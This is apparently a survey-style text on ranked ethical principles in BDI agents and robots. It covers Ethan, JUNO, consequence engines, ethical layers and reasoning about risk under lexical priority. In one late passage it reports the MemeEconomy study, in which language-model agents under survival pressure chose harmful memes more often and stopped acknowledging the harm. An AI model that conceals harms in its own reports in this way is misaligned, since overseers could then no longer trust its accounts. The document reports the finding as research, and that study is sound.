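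In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
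4. No single person's preferences always prevail.

A designer who merges people's rankings of three or more principles therefore has to give up at least one condition, usually the third. Under a points system, a principle might get two points for each first place and one for each second. Suppose three of five people rank autonomy first, health second and privacy third, while the other two rank health first, privacy second and autonomy third. Health wins with 7 points to autonomy's 6. Without privacy on the list, autonomy beats health by three votes to two. Including privacy therefore changes which principle comes first, even though everyone ranks it below health. For the resident, the daughter and the nurse, the points system gives a three-way tie.

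The theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone. If people also said how much each principle mattered to them, a designer could add up the answers, but would have to assume that one person's "very important" means the same as another's. The theorem also doesn't show that fair compromise is impossible, or that any particular group will disagree in a way that causes problems.

It is also no objection to an agent that ranks its own principles. Here the principles correspond to the voters and the possible actions to the options. An agent that follows its top principle, and uses the others only to break ties, meets the first three conditions but breaks the fourth, because the top principle always prevails. It would be unjust for a group to overrule the same person every time. Overruling a principle every time isn't unjust to the principle, though it can be unjust to the people whose interests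 the principle protects.

### When two contexts apply at once

Even an order that everyone accepts may hold only in some circumstances. When two of Ethan's contexts overlap, the agent may be unable to compare two outcomes because no single list ranks both, as with φ2 and φ3 in the example from Dennis and colleagues.

Their scenarios contain such a pair. In the list for avoiding an intruder, rank 3 is hitting an object on the ground and rank 4 is hitting an aircraft. In the list for low fuel, rank 3 is the same, but rank 4 is damaging critical infrastructure. Suppose an aircraft that is low on fuel meets an intruder. It can return to base and risk a collision with the intruder, or land on the empty public road, which risks damaging infrastructure and breaks the 500-foot rule.

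An agent that pooled the two lists would treat the rank 4 concerns as equal and compare the lower ranks. It would find that landing also breaks a rank 2 rule, so it would risk the mid-air collision. Nobody decided that an aircraft and a road matter equally; the two outcomes have the same number only because each is one place above hitting objects in its own list.

So the agent must distinguish "equally bad" from "not comparable". It can still rule out some plans, since a plan whose only risk is hitting an object is better than both of these. But it needs other guidance to choose among the remaining plans, and in an emergency it has no time to ask for it. Dennis and colleagues say plan selection would have to be extended to handle such cases, and leave this to later work.

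### Switching the ethics with the context

In 2021, Dennis and colleagues described in general terms how an agent could change its ethical encoding as its situation changes. They pair each context with a guard, a logical formula that is true when the context applies, and with an update that alters the encoding. Their agent, JUNO, combines a BDI-style decision cycle with HERA, a separate program for ethical reasoning.

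On every cycle, JUNO gathers new information, works out which guards are true, applies the matching updates to a fresh copy of its default encoding and passes the result to HERA. In the smart home example, people's safety has a default value of 50, being able to see has 10 and using electricity has −1. At night, the value of being able to see drops to 0, and being awake gets a value of −1. Because JUNO starts from the default each time, the night-time values disappear in the morning without a rule to cancel them.

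If several contexts apply, JUNO makes their updates one after another. The order could affect the result, so Dennis and colleagues require contexts to be consistent, meaning that two contexts that can hold together must give the same value to any outcome they both mention. This condition is easy to break. One of the paper's examples has a context for night, in which seeing has no value, and its case study has one for night when people are awake, in which seeing does have value. A designer who put both into one agent would break the condition, because the first context applies whenever the second does. The designer would have to narrow the first to "night, and people are asleep".

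The condition detects contexts that contradict each other. It doesn't detect a missing comparison like the one between φ2 and φ3, because those contexts don't contradict each other. JUNO would compare the outcomes anyway, because every outcome has a value on a single scale. If different people had written the two contexts, one might have used 10 for a serious harm and the other for a trivial one, and JUNO couldn't detect the mismatch.

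The updates change the encoding but not the moral theory that HERA applies to it, and the theory can matter more than the context. Suppose noisy children are disturbing a parent who wants to watch television. With a utilitarian reasoner, which maximises total value, JUNO turns on the games console to keep them quiet. With a Kantian reasoner, which forbids using people merely as means, it doesn't, because the children would be serving the parent's purposes. But if the parent wants quiet to wrap Christmas presents, the Kantian reasoner allows the console too, since the presents benefit the children.

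*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* lets the context determine the order of a robot's objectives. Its algorithm computes a separate course of action for each context. A robot that just switched between them could keep moving back and forth, entering an area in one context and leaving it in the next, so the algorithm combines them into a single policy without such cycles. The method worked in simulation and on a mobile robot. It assumes that someone has supplied the orders or that the robot can infer them from experts' data, and that each state always belongs to the same context.

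### Asking the place what harm means there

All these methods need someone to describe the context beforehand. For unknown places, Dennis and colleagues propose a "context agent" that would tell the aircraft what counts as harm there. The agent could also help the aircraft compare outcomes from any number of places using a single order, if each local outcome took the rank of the general concern it breaches.

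The general order is too coarse for some choices, though. If the aircraft without brakes can't turn left, it can either turn right, which risks hitting a person and damaging the aircraft itself, or continue straight on, which risks hitting a manned aircraft. If the airport's agent classed both collisions simply as harm to people, they would rank equally, and the added risk of damage to the aircraft itself would count against turning right. The agent would then continue towards the manned aircraft, although Ethan's hand-written list ranks that collision as the worst outcome.

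The aircraft would also have to trust whoever programmed the context agent. An airport could report damage to its runway lights as harm to people, arguing that later flights depend on them. The aircraft keeps its ranking private but gets its definitions from the airport, so it could not tell whether the report was a fair warning or a way to protect the airport's equipment.

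## Where ethical reasoning sits in the agent's decision cycle

A ranking can affect only the choices for which the agent consults it, and designers disagree about how often it should do so. An Ethan aircraft consults its ranking only when it has no ordinary plans left, whereas the share-trading agents put every trade through the ethical judgement process. Other designers leave a robot's controller mostly unchanged and add a governor to check the actions it proposes. Dennis traces this disagreement to whether all decisions are ethical decisions. Designers of governors assume that some aren't, so they can confine ethical reasoning to one part of the system.

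### Ethics as a fallback

Dennis and colleagues built Ethan by extending an existing BDI language called Gwendolen, whose agents follow the usual decision cycle. Ethan changes what happens when the agent needs a plan:

1. The agent leaves out any plan it has already tried for the current goal.
2. If any plans remain, it selects the most ethical one and begins to carry it out.
3. It records that plan against the goal, along with the values it used to fill in the plan's variables, presumably so that the same plan with a different route counts as untried.
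4. If no plans remain, it sends an outside planner its current goal and the ethical concerns that apply in its current context.
5. The planner returns new plans, each marked with the concerns it might violate. The agent adds them to its library and selects again.

The agent needs the record to give up on a plan that isn't working. In the encounter with the erratic intruder, the ordinary plan ends with a fixed wait for the right turn to take effect. If the sensors still report the intruder after that, the agent looks for a plan again. Without a record, it might keep turning right for as long as the intruder kept coming. But the record can also make the agent give up too soon, because it rules out a second right turn that might succeed once the other pilot has noticed the danger.

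In step 4, the agent tells the planner which concerns apply but not how it ranks them. Dennis and colleagues considered having the agent send its whole policy and the planner return the single most ethical plan, but decided against this because they prefer to keep the policy private. They don't say when disclosure would do harm, but an airport that knew how an aircraft ranked its concerns could, for example, keep it off a runway by marking that route with the aircraft's highest-ranked concern.

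The ranking is only partly private, because a planner that sees what the aircraft does next can infer some of it. Suppose the planner offers the aircraft without brakes a left turn that risks the runway lights and a right turn that risks a person. If the aircraft turns left, the planner can infer that protecting the person ranks above protecting the lights.

Keeping the ranks from the planner also makes planning harder, because the planner can't search for the least bad plan without them. It might stop after finding three routes that all endanger people, when a fourth would only have broken some lights. Dennis and colleagues did not face this problem because they wrote the planner's replies by hand for each scenario. Their scenarios therefore show what the agent does with correctly marked plans, but not whether a real planner could produce such plans in an emergency.

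A single wrong mark can reverse the agent's choice. If the planner fails to detect the member of staff to the right of the runway, the right turn appears to risk only the aircraft, at rank 1, while the left turn risks the aircraft and the lights, at ranks 1 and 2. The agent therefore turns right, towards the person. It also turns right if the planner detects that person but wrongly reports another on the left, because both turns then appear to violate the rank 3 concern about people, and the left turn also risks the lights.

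The agent never uses the ethical ranking to examine its ordinary plans. It makes the first right turn away from the intruder without comparing it with other options, because Dennis and colleagues assume that plans verified against the Rules of the Air are ethical. Even if there were a glider on the right, the agent would not use the ranking until after the turn had failed. The assumption is fairly safe in aviation, where regulators have refined the rules over decades, but it would be much less safe for a household robot, whose ordinary plans might be one programmer's guesses.

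In return, the designer only has to write concerns for emergencies, and a mistake in the ranking can't disturb a routine flight. But the ethical reasoning starts when the agent has the least time for it. The aircraft has already used time on the right turn and the wait before it contacts the planner, and each further attempt takes more.

Ethan cannot reject a plan for being too slow, though some other BDI languages support reasoning about time. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, which compares agents that take account of social or legal rules, describes work on what an agent should drop when it can't do everything in time. That work assumes the agent knows beforehand how long each plan will take, which is hard to predict when an intruder is behaving erratically.

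### Checking every decision

An agent that applies ethical reasoning to every decision would compare the right turn with the alternatives before turning. The share-trading agents work this way, and so does JUNO, the smart-home agent that Dennis and colleagues designed.

This requires more computation. Robin Hood's program applies six principles to eleven actions, so it has to compute 66 verdicts before he does anything, even wait. A program could do that almost instantly, but an aircraft whose software evaluated a thousand headings several times a second would need a much faster method.

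The designer also has more to write, and any mistake in the encoding now affects everyday behaviour, which can make it easier to notice. If someone reversed the ranks in an agent that used them all day, its owner would probably notice within hours, whereas in Ethan the same mistake could go unnoticed for years, until the brakes failed.

The traders checked every decision ethically, but when they dealt in companies they had no moral views about, the process approved the trades without having anything to assess. An investigator who saw that each trade had passed an ethical test could easily overestimate what the test had covered.

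The programmer may also have to alter the BDI interpreter, which is a practical obstacle. Three of the designs in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, N-Jason, NBDI and ν-BDI, can select plans and can violate norms when necessary, but none runs on an off-the-shelf BDI platform. A governor avoids much of this work because a programmer can attach it to an existing controller.

### A governor that simulates the outcomes

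The "consequence engine" that Alan Winfield and colleagues built for robots predicts the outcome of each available action, unlike Arkin's rule-based governor for weapons. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain how the engine works in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* and rebuild it in a form they can verify.

In their example, a robot is heading for a goal while a person walks towards a hole. The engine intercepts the robot's choice of action, simulates every option, and scores the result for each party: 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. Suppose the robot has two options:

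| Action | Result for the person | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the goal | falls into the hole, 10 | safe, 0 |
| Step into the person's path | collision, 4 | collision, 4 |

The robot would normally avoid bumping into people, but here it steps into the person's path. The rebuilt engine reaches this result by filtering the actions for one type of party at a time:

```
total(t, a) = sum of the scores of action a's predicted outcomes for parties of type t
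best(t, A)  = the actions in A with the lowest total(t, a)
remaining   = best(robots, best(humans, all available actions))
```

The robot's ordinary selection method then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

The engine treats any harm to a human as worse than any harm to a robot, but it adds up the scores for harms to humans. With the scores above, it chooses two people being bumped (a total of 8) over one person falling into the hole (10), but chooses the fall over three people being bumped (12). A designer who picked 4 and 10 just to put the outcomes in order would have settled this trade-off without intending to. The strict order between humans and robots, by contrast, allows no trade-offs. Dennis and colleagues point out that the engine can't let a robot come slightly too close to a person to save itself from destruction.

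Winfield and colleagues had tested the original engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Other e-pucks stood in for people and were programmed to avoid collisions, so the ethical robot could divert them by getting in their way. It succeeded every time when one "person" was heading for the hole. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on which e-puck moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. A better ranking would not have helped in the runs where the robot couldn't get there in time.

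The rebuilt version exposed a different weakness. Dennis and colleagues put the robot and two people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. On each turn, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. One person never fell in, but the other fell with a probability of about 72%.

The robot's first move determined who fell, although the engine had treated that choice as ethically neutral. Before either person had moved, the engine detected no danger to them, so it let the ordinary selection method choose among the safe squares. That method sent the robot to a far corner because it was the safe square closest to the robot's goal. From there, the hole was between the robot and the second person, and the robot couldn't reach them in a straight line without falling in. The engine simulates only one action ahead, so it didn't consider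 that the robot would be unable to help anyone from that corner.

The 72% figure applies only to this crude grid, but the same problem arises with any governor that leaves ties to the ordinary controller, because the controller's goals then determine where the agent will be when an emergency begins.

### A governor that makes its own proposals

A governor that only assesses proposals can't rescue anyone unless the controller proposes a rescue. Winfield's controller avoided this problem by proposing every possible move, which was practical because the arena was small and could be divided into squares. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues gave the governor its own planner in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019).

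They call it an ethical layer. A typical robot controller turns a goal such as fetching a drink into tasks such as moving to the fridge, and then turns the tasks into movements. The ethical layer intervenes between tasks and movements:

1. The controller proposes some tasks.
2. A simulation module predicts where each task would leave the robot and the person, and how close each would come to danger.
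3. If every proposed task would leave the person too close to danger, a BDI agent in the layer calls the planner.
4. The planner suggests three points at which the robot could block the person's path. One is the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along.
5. The layer simulates these options too, and the BDI agent compares all the tasks under its ranked rules and passes on the best one.

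The layer repeats this about once a second. It also keeps a time-stamped log of the options, the predictions and the reasons for each choice. Bremner and colleagues call this log an ethical black box, after an aircraft's flight recorder.

The ranked rules are again Asimov's laws. Bremner and colleagues make exact measurement less rigid by setting thresholds. Any two tasks that keep the person more than 1.5 metres from danger count as equally safe, and the robot compares exact distances only when both tasks leave the person closer than that. This lets the lower laws affect the choice without making the robot's preferences circular, because it is equivalent to treating every distance above 1.5 metres as 1.5. The printed formula reverses the comparison and prefers tasks that leave the person closer to danger, so anyone who copies the method should follow the prose description instead.

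In the experiments, one NAO, a small humanoid robot, played the person and another ran the ethical layer. The arena contained two objects, A and B, and the ethical robot treated A as dangerous.

| The "person" | The ethical robot's objective | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| stood still | A, its own objective | went to B instead |
| stood still | A, on the person's orders | went to A |
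| walked towards A | B, its own objective | blocked the person, then went to B |
| walked towards A | A, on the person's orders | blocked the person, then went to A |
| walked towards A | B, with an added rule favouring a longer wait at the meeting point | blocked the person closer to A, then went to B |

The robot followed the order of the laws each time, but Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial of each kind, so the table doesn't provide a success rate to compare with the e-pucks' 58%.

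The simulator often slightly misjudged travel times. In the third and fourth trials, the robot reached the person from the side instead of the front, and succeeded because it kept updating its plan. In the fifth, the added rule made it choose a point where it expected to arrive well before the person. The extra time made up for the errors, and the robot met the person directly on the path.

Larger errors could make it fail. The simulator assumes that people walk in a straight line towards an object, don't know which objects are dangerous, and stop when a robot comes within half a metre. Someone who stepped around the robot would walk on into danger, and the robot would block a technician on the way to repair the dangerous object.

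The person's speed is also a problem. The robot playing the person moved at about two centimetres a second, half as fast as the robot rescuing it. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 1.4 metres in the one second between decisions, almost the whole safety margin. If the person is faster than the robot, the robot may not be able to reach any point on the person's path in time.

The layer can also fail to choose a task, because it selects one only if it beats every other. If two tasks tied for best, exactly equal on every measure, it would select neither. Bremner and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. The consequence engine handles ties more safely by keeping both actions and letting the ordinary method pick one.

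Despite these problems, such a governor fills the main gap in Ethan because it examines ordinary tasks before the robot carries them out. It requires a simulator, a second planner and constant computation, and its protection is limited by how accurately the simulator models people.

### Several advisers and an arbiter

A movement simulator can predict whether someone will fall into a hole, but not whether they will feel spied on. Dennis points to a framework by Rafael Cardoso and colleagues in which a separate BDI agent reasons about each consideration, such as safety, privacy or dignity. When the system has to act, each agent recommends an action, and an arbiter chooses among the recommendations. The framework runs in ordinary Jason, without changes to the decision cycle.

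In one test, a robot accompanies a person around a site with patches of radiation. The safety agent recommends staying close enough to give warnings, while the autonomy agent recommends moving away when the robot has hovered for more than three steps in a row. Each gives its recommendation a score of up to 3, and the arbiter multiplies the safety scores by 1.2 before choosing the highest-scoring recommendation.

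That weight raises safety scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6, so safety wins when the two agents give equal scores, but a 2 for safety still loses to a 3 for autonomy. When Cardoso and colleagues gave autonomy more weight, the person walked into more radiation. Giving safety more weight made the robot annoy the person more often without reducing their exposure, because the warnings already had high scores.

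A second test uses a ranking. A smart home detects that a teenager has been smoking, and its agents for safety, law, privacy and reliability, in that order of priority, each rate possible actions "yes", "no" or "maybe". The arbiter forwards every action that gets a "yes". If there are none, it uses the ranking to choose among the "maybes". A "yes" from the lowest-ranked agent therefore beats a "maybe" from the highest, so if the reliability agent gives a "yes" to logging the incident and the safety agent gives a "maybe" to telling the parents, the home logs the incident. If several agents give a "yes", the home takes the first action on the list, regardless of the ranking.

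This governor shares a weakness with Ethan, which is that the developer decides which actions to submit to it and the system performs the others unexamined. It also has its own weakness in that the arbiter waits for every agent to reply, so one crashed agent could prevent any decision.

### Learned beliefs and generated plans

Most of these systems get their beliefs and plans from hand-written code, but newer agents increasingly get them from machine learning. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers on learning in BDI agents and similar designs, and found that 50 used language models. Planning was the most common use of learning. It appeared in 62 papers, and in 51 of those the agent generated new plans. Only three papers used learning to filter the agent's possible intentions, and none used it to work out which options the agent had.

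So learned components mostly supply the material that a ranking works on. Using their outputs as beliefs is difficult because the outputs are uncertain and often overconfident, whereas a BDI agent either holds a belief or doesn't. If a vision model gives a 60% chance that someone is standing to the right of the runway, a programmer has to decide whether the agent should record a person there. This decision may affect what the aircraft does more than how the ranking places hitting people. Agiollo and Omicini also found that only 25 of the 98 designs could update their models after deployment, so a model may become less accurate as its surroundings change.

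Some agents also use learned models to judge whether they have achieved a goal. In an agent like Ethan, an error in such a model could cause the agent to skip ethical reasoning. If the model wrongly classified the intruder aircraft as avoided, the agent would drop the goal without consulting its ranking of principles.

Ethan has no real planner, and a language model could fill that gap by generating plans. But a language model usually writes its plans as text, which Agiollo and Omicini consider hard to verify, and it may invent facts, such as an empty taxiway to steer onto. They warn that this can lead an agent to violate norms and laws. The text also doesn't mark which concerns a plan might violate, so another component has to add that information.

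One remedy is to have the language model describe the problem in a formal language and leave the planning to conventional software. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on the Planetarium benchmark, most of the models' descriptions were valid in form, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. The benchmark is a few years old, and current models probably do better. But this kind of error is a particular problem for a ranking. If the model leaves the member of staff out of the description, the planner can produce a route that is provably correct for the problem as described, with no mark showing that it endangers anybody.

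Designers can avoid language models here by generating plans from logic, as in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025). They can also use a learned model to suggest actions and leave the decision to the agent. In a design by Montagna and colleagues, described in the survey, a learned decision tree suggests an action by adding a belief to a Jason agent. The agent then either follows the suggestion or relies on expert-written knowledge. This choice remains explicit, so a programmer could add a ranking there.

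Letting a language model hold the ranking itself is riskier. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), language-model agents choose memes to post and earn "karma" for them. Each round, an agent writes down its beliefs, including any harm it recognises in the memes, then its order of priorities, then its choice. These agents resemble BDI agents with ranked principles, but no separate program applies the ranking to the options. Under pressure to survive, agents that had previously acknowledged every harmful choice made such choices more often and stopped acknowledging them. *MemeEconomy* treats the written beliefs and priorities as behaviour to compare with the agents' choices, without assuming they reveal how the agents reasoned.

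Giving a language model a more formal vocabulary helps only a little. When Zuppiroli and colleagues gave a model their BDI ontology, it sometimes revealed contradictions in an agent's mental states, but not consistently in their small sample.

An Ethan-style selection step would stop a model from stating one order of priorities and following another, because ordinary code would choose the plan. But the code would still depend on the risks marked on each plan. If the same model wrote the plans and marked their risks, it could leave out the harm, as the agents in *MemeEconomy* did, and the code would rank the harmful plan as the most ethical one available.

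## Choosing when consequences are delayed or uncertain

Ethan's marks leave out how likely a harm is, and the ethical judgement process usually considers one immediate action at a time. Neither method lets the agent discount a remote risk or evaluate the order in which events happen.

### A remote risk of a grave harm

Suppose an aircraft low on fuel can land on a quiet road or in a field with power lines. Landing on the road carries a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person, which has rank 5. Landing in the field carries a 95% chance of cutting the lines, which has rank 4, and no chance of hitting anyone. If the planner marks every concern that a plan might violate, the agent lands in the field and almost certainly causes a power cut. In the published low-fuel scenario, the agent chooses an empty road, but only because whoever wrote the marks for that option by hand treated the small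 risk to people as zero.

Adding probabilities to a strict ranking doesn't change the answer. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a method that gives each outcome a separate score at each level of priority and then averages the scores level by level:

```
EU(i, A) = sum over outcomes O of  Pr(O given A) × score(i, O)
```

The agent then compares the averages lexicographically. In this example, hitting a person scores −1 at the first level, and cutting the lines scores −1 at the second. The table compares this method with three others.

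| Rule | Road | Field with power lines | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan's marks | {5} | {4} | field |
| Average at each level | (−0.000001, 0) | (0, −0.95) | field |
| The same, ignoring risks below 10 in a million | (0, 0) | (0, −0.95) | road |
| Expected value, if hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad | −0.001 | −0.95 | road |

An agent that used expected values would choose the field only if hitting a person were more than 950,000 times as bad as cutting the lines. Weights that double with each rank can reproduce Ethan's order when outcomes are certain, but here they give the road an expected harm of 0.000032 and the field 15.2. If risks can be arbitrarily small, no finite weights will reproduce a strict order.

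Averaging at each level improves on Ethan's marks by distinguishing between risks of different sizes. In Smith's example, a doctor has three drugs for a fatal disease, with a 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 probability of killing the patient. The averages favour the third drug, whereas Ethan would give all three the same mark. But almost every action carries some chance of killing somebody, and two such chances are rarely equal, so the agent would hardly ever reach the second level. For example, it would let a friend suffer any number of headaches rather than drive to a pharmacy, because driving could kill someone.

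### Where to set a threshold

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute priorities cause problems whenever the facts are uncertain. An agent that must avoid any chance of a grave harm can do almost nothing, while a priority that covers only harm that is certain almost never applies. Forbidding only risks above a threshold avoids both problems, but it can allow each of two actions and still forbid the pair. Suppose the threshold is 10 in a million and an aircraft is considering two deliveries, each with a 6-in-a-million risk of killing somebody. Each delivery is acceptable whether or not the aircraft makes the other, but the two together are forbidden because their combined risk is about 12 in a million.

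When software makes the same choice many times, small risks add up. If a fleet of aircraft makes 10,000 landings, each with a one-in-a-million risk of causing a death, the chance of at least one death is about 1%. The designer has to decide whether the risk threshold applies to one landing, one aircraft's working life or the whole fleet.

The result can also depend on how the planner lists the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of ten million headache pills, some of them poisoned, and an agent that ignores risks below one in five million. The agent can ignore the risk if one pill is poisoned, but not if ten are, because the risk is then one in a million. But if the model treats each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, every outcome stays below the threshold and the agent may hand over a pill. A planner would create the same problem if it listed each person who might step onto the road as a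 separate outcome. Smith proposes to define negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of how improbable.

Smith also wants the agent to keep small probabilities on record and discount them only when it makes a decision. The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach would leave them out of the model from the start, as happens in Ethan if the planner doesn't mark remote risks. If a camera then detected a cyclist near the road, the agent would have no probability to update.

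Any particular threshold is also hard to justify. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) warn that accepting more risk when the benefits are greater could turn an absolute rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

Even if an agent knows what it intends, an absolute rule against intentionally harming the innocent still requires a threshold for how sure the agent must be that somebody isn't innocent. Huemer discusses the objection that people may have unconscious intentions, but this has less force against a BDI agent, which stores its intentions explicitly.

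### Values that cover a whole course of events

To deal with delay, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, evaluate the whole history that a plan produces, meaning its sequence of actions and states of the world. They write values in linear temporal logic, which adds expressions for time to ordinary logic:

```
X p      p is true at the next moment
p U q    p stays true until q becomes true
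G p      p is true from now on
F p      p is true at some point
```

A value can depend on the order of events. For example, a rule may require a robot to close an outside door immediately after opening it in cold weather. The paper's definition of G ("always") omits a negation, so as printed, "always not dangerous" would require danger at every moment, but the paper's example uses the intended meaning.

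The agent's value base is a list of sets, Ω1 to Ωm, with the most important values in Ω1. A lower number therefore means a higher priority, the reverse of Ethan's ranks. Write Sat(k, π) for the values in Ωk that plan π satisfies. Plan π2 is better than plan π1 if, for some level k:

```
Sat(k, π1) is a proper subset of Sat(k, π2)
Sat(j, π1) = Sat(j, π2)   for every level j before k
```

This version can't compare two plans if each satisfies a value at the deciding level that the other doesn't. An alternative version can compare any two plans because it counts the satisfied values at each level, much as Ethan counts violations.

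The agent's desires form one more set, and a number called the degree of morality, μ (mu), determines its place in the list. At μ = 1 the desires come before every value, and at μ = m + 1 they come after all of them.

In the paper's example, a robot is delivering blood in a hospital and somebody is in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous and its second is never to annoy anyone. It desires to arrive, and to arrive without delay. Away from the theatre, the two plans compare as follows:

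| Plan | Never dangerous | Never annoying | Arrives | Arrives without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sound horn, then move | yes | no | yes | yes |

At μ = 3, both values come before the desires. The plans are equally dangerous, but asking causes less annoyance, so the robot asks. At μ = 2, the desires come before the value about annoyance, so the robot sounds its horn. Near the theatre it would still ask, because sounding the horn there fails the value about danger. It would sound the horn there only at μ = 1, so Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to μ = 2 or 3.

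One proposal is to lower μ to 2 for an urgent delivery to a patient in surgery. The robot then behaves correctly, but it is odd to describe it as becoming "less moral" in order to help a patient. A designer could instead add a value that patients should not have to wait for blood, and leave the robot's desires at the bottom of the list.

Values in this model are either satisfied or violated. Once the robot has annoyed someone, no action in the example makes "annoyed" false again, so every later plan violates the second value. The robot then has no ethical reason to avoid sounding the horn again, as long as it is away from the theatre.

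The method's choices are easy to explain, because when one plan is better than another, a single level always decides between them. A computer can compare two given plans quickly, but establishing that no better plan exists is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. All known methods for solving it can take exponential time.

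Their 2022 model assumes that every action has a known result. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, by Grandi, Lorini and Parker, presents a multi-agent version in which the result depends on what others do. An agent can compare plans by their best possible outcomes, by their worst, or by the blame it would deserve for causing or failing to prevent a violation. If the person near the road counts as another agent, comparing the worst outcomes favours the field, however unlikely the collision is. Comparing the best outcomes gives a tie, because either landing could end without damage. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) develops the idea of responsibility further, using the same kind of value base.

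### Judging a decision from its possible endings

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed hypothetical retrospection, a procedure in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. Suppose someone can either have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. The procedure favours the coin toss, because someone who loses can still defend having taken an even chance of something far better, while someone who takes the apple has given up that chance.

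Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program. It creates an argument for each action from the viewpoint of each possible outcome, then tests the argument against the alternatives with two questions:

1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that an outcome of another action did not?
2. Was this action more likely to violate the principle than the other action was?

If both answers are yes, the agent has reason to regret the action in that outcome. The program chooses the action with the lowest total probability of such regret.

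The test case is a university library system that could recommend a useful book to a student who has started revising late, but only by using other students' borrowing records without permission. The student has a 54% chance of passing with the recommendation and a 30% chance without it, and there is a 5% chance that the other students find out. If discovery is as bad as a pass is good, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, against 0.30 for not recommending it, so the system recommends it. If discovery is five times as bad, the expected value of recommending the book falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, so the system doesn't recommend it.

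With only one utilitarian theory, the action with the highest expected value never leads to regret, because the second question always rules out regret for that action. The procedure becomes distinctive when theories conflict. Suppose the program assigns value only to the student passing, but also has a rule against misusing data. Recommending the book then breaks the rule whatever the outcome, so the probability of regret is 1. Not recommending it leads to regret if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the program doesn't recommend it.

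Hypothetical retrospection still has the problem of remote risks. The 2023 program lets designers put some harms in a higher class than others, and Kolker and colleagues admit that a harm in the higher class takes priority however improbable it is, so the aircraft in the landing case would still choose the field.

### Planning with several moral theories

The library system makes one choice. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure to sequences of choices. It starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It adds a set of moral theories, the information each theory uses (such as total welfare or whether anyone broke a law), and a ranking of the theories that allows ties. Ties represent uncertainty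 about which theory is right.

The program compares policies instead of single actions. A policy specifies what to do in every state at every time step, and each course of events it might produce is a history. The program calculates the probability of regret, which the paper calls non-acceptability, over these histories. An objection to a history under one theory doesn't count if the policy is better than the alternative under a higher-ranked theory.

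In one example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In a simple version, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before a delivery, so waiting gives him a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of survival. If he steals the insulin at once, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death scores −10, the expected value is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

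Now give a utilitarian theory and an absolute ban on stealing the same rank, and compare these two policies:

| Policy | Utilitarian objection | Objection from the ban | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | when Hal dies, 0.84 | none | 0.84 |
| Steal | none | always, 1 | 1 |

Under the procedure, Hal should wait. When theories have equal rank, it compares only how probable the objections are, not how serious, so a certain theft outweighs an 84% chance of death. This calculation follows the paper's description in words, which counts each theory once per history. The printed formula counts every attacking argument, so describing the alternative policy's outcomes in finer detail could change its result, much as in Smith's pill example.

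The planning program works in two stages:

1. It searches forward from the starting state and keeps the undominated policies. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well on every moral consideration and on cost, and better on at least one.
2. It lists the histories of the remaining policies, applies the two questions, and selects the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. If several tie, it selects the cheapest.

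The designer can also set a goal and a budget for reaching it. Without a budget, an agent managing a company's money might keep giving to charity until the company went bankrupt.

The main experiment uses a longer version of Hal's case, with 20 steps of ten minutes. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step and Carla a 10% chance. Hal has a 20% chance of arrest on the way to Carla's house, and can leave money for the insulin. Kolker and colleagues varied the theories and their order:

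| Theories | Non-acceptability | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | 0.109 | steal |
| Hal's welfare first | 0 | steal |
| Carla's welfare first | 0 | wait at home |
| Both equal, with a ban on stealing | 0.237 | steal |
| Both equal, with a ban on stealing without compensation | 0.147 | steal and leave a large sum |

A reader can reproduce these figures by hand. Hal takes the insulin only if he survives two steps and avoids arrest, and the probability of this is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. The ban on stealing adds this amount. A large payment has a 30% chance of being too small, so the ban on uncompensated theft adds 0.3 × 0.128, or about 0.038. Carla must then survive 18 steps without insulin, so the chance that Hal steals it and she dies is 0.128 × (1 − 0.9^18), or about 0.109.

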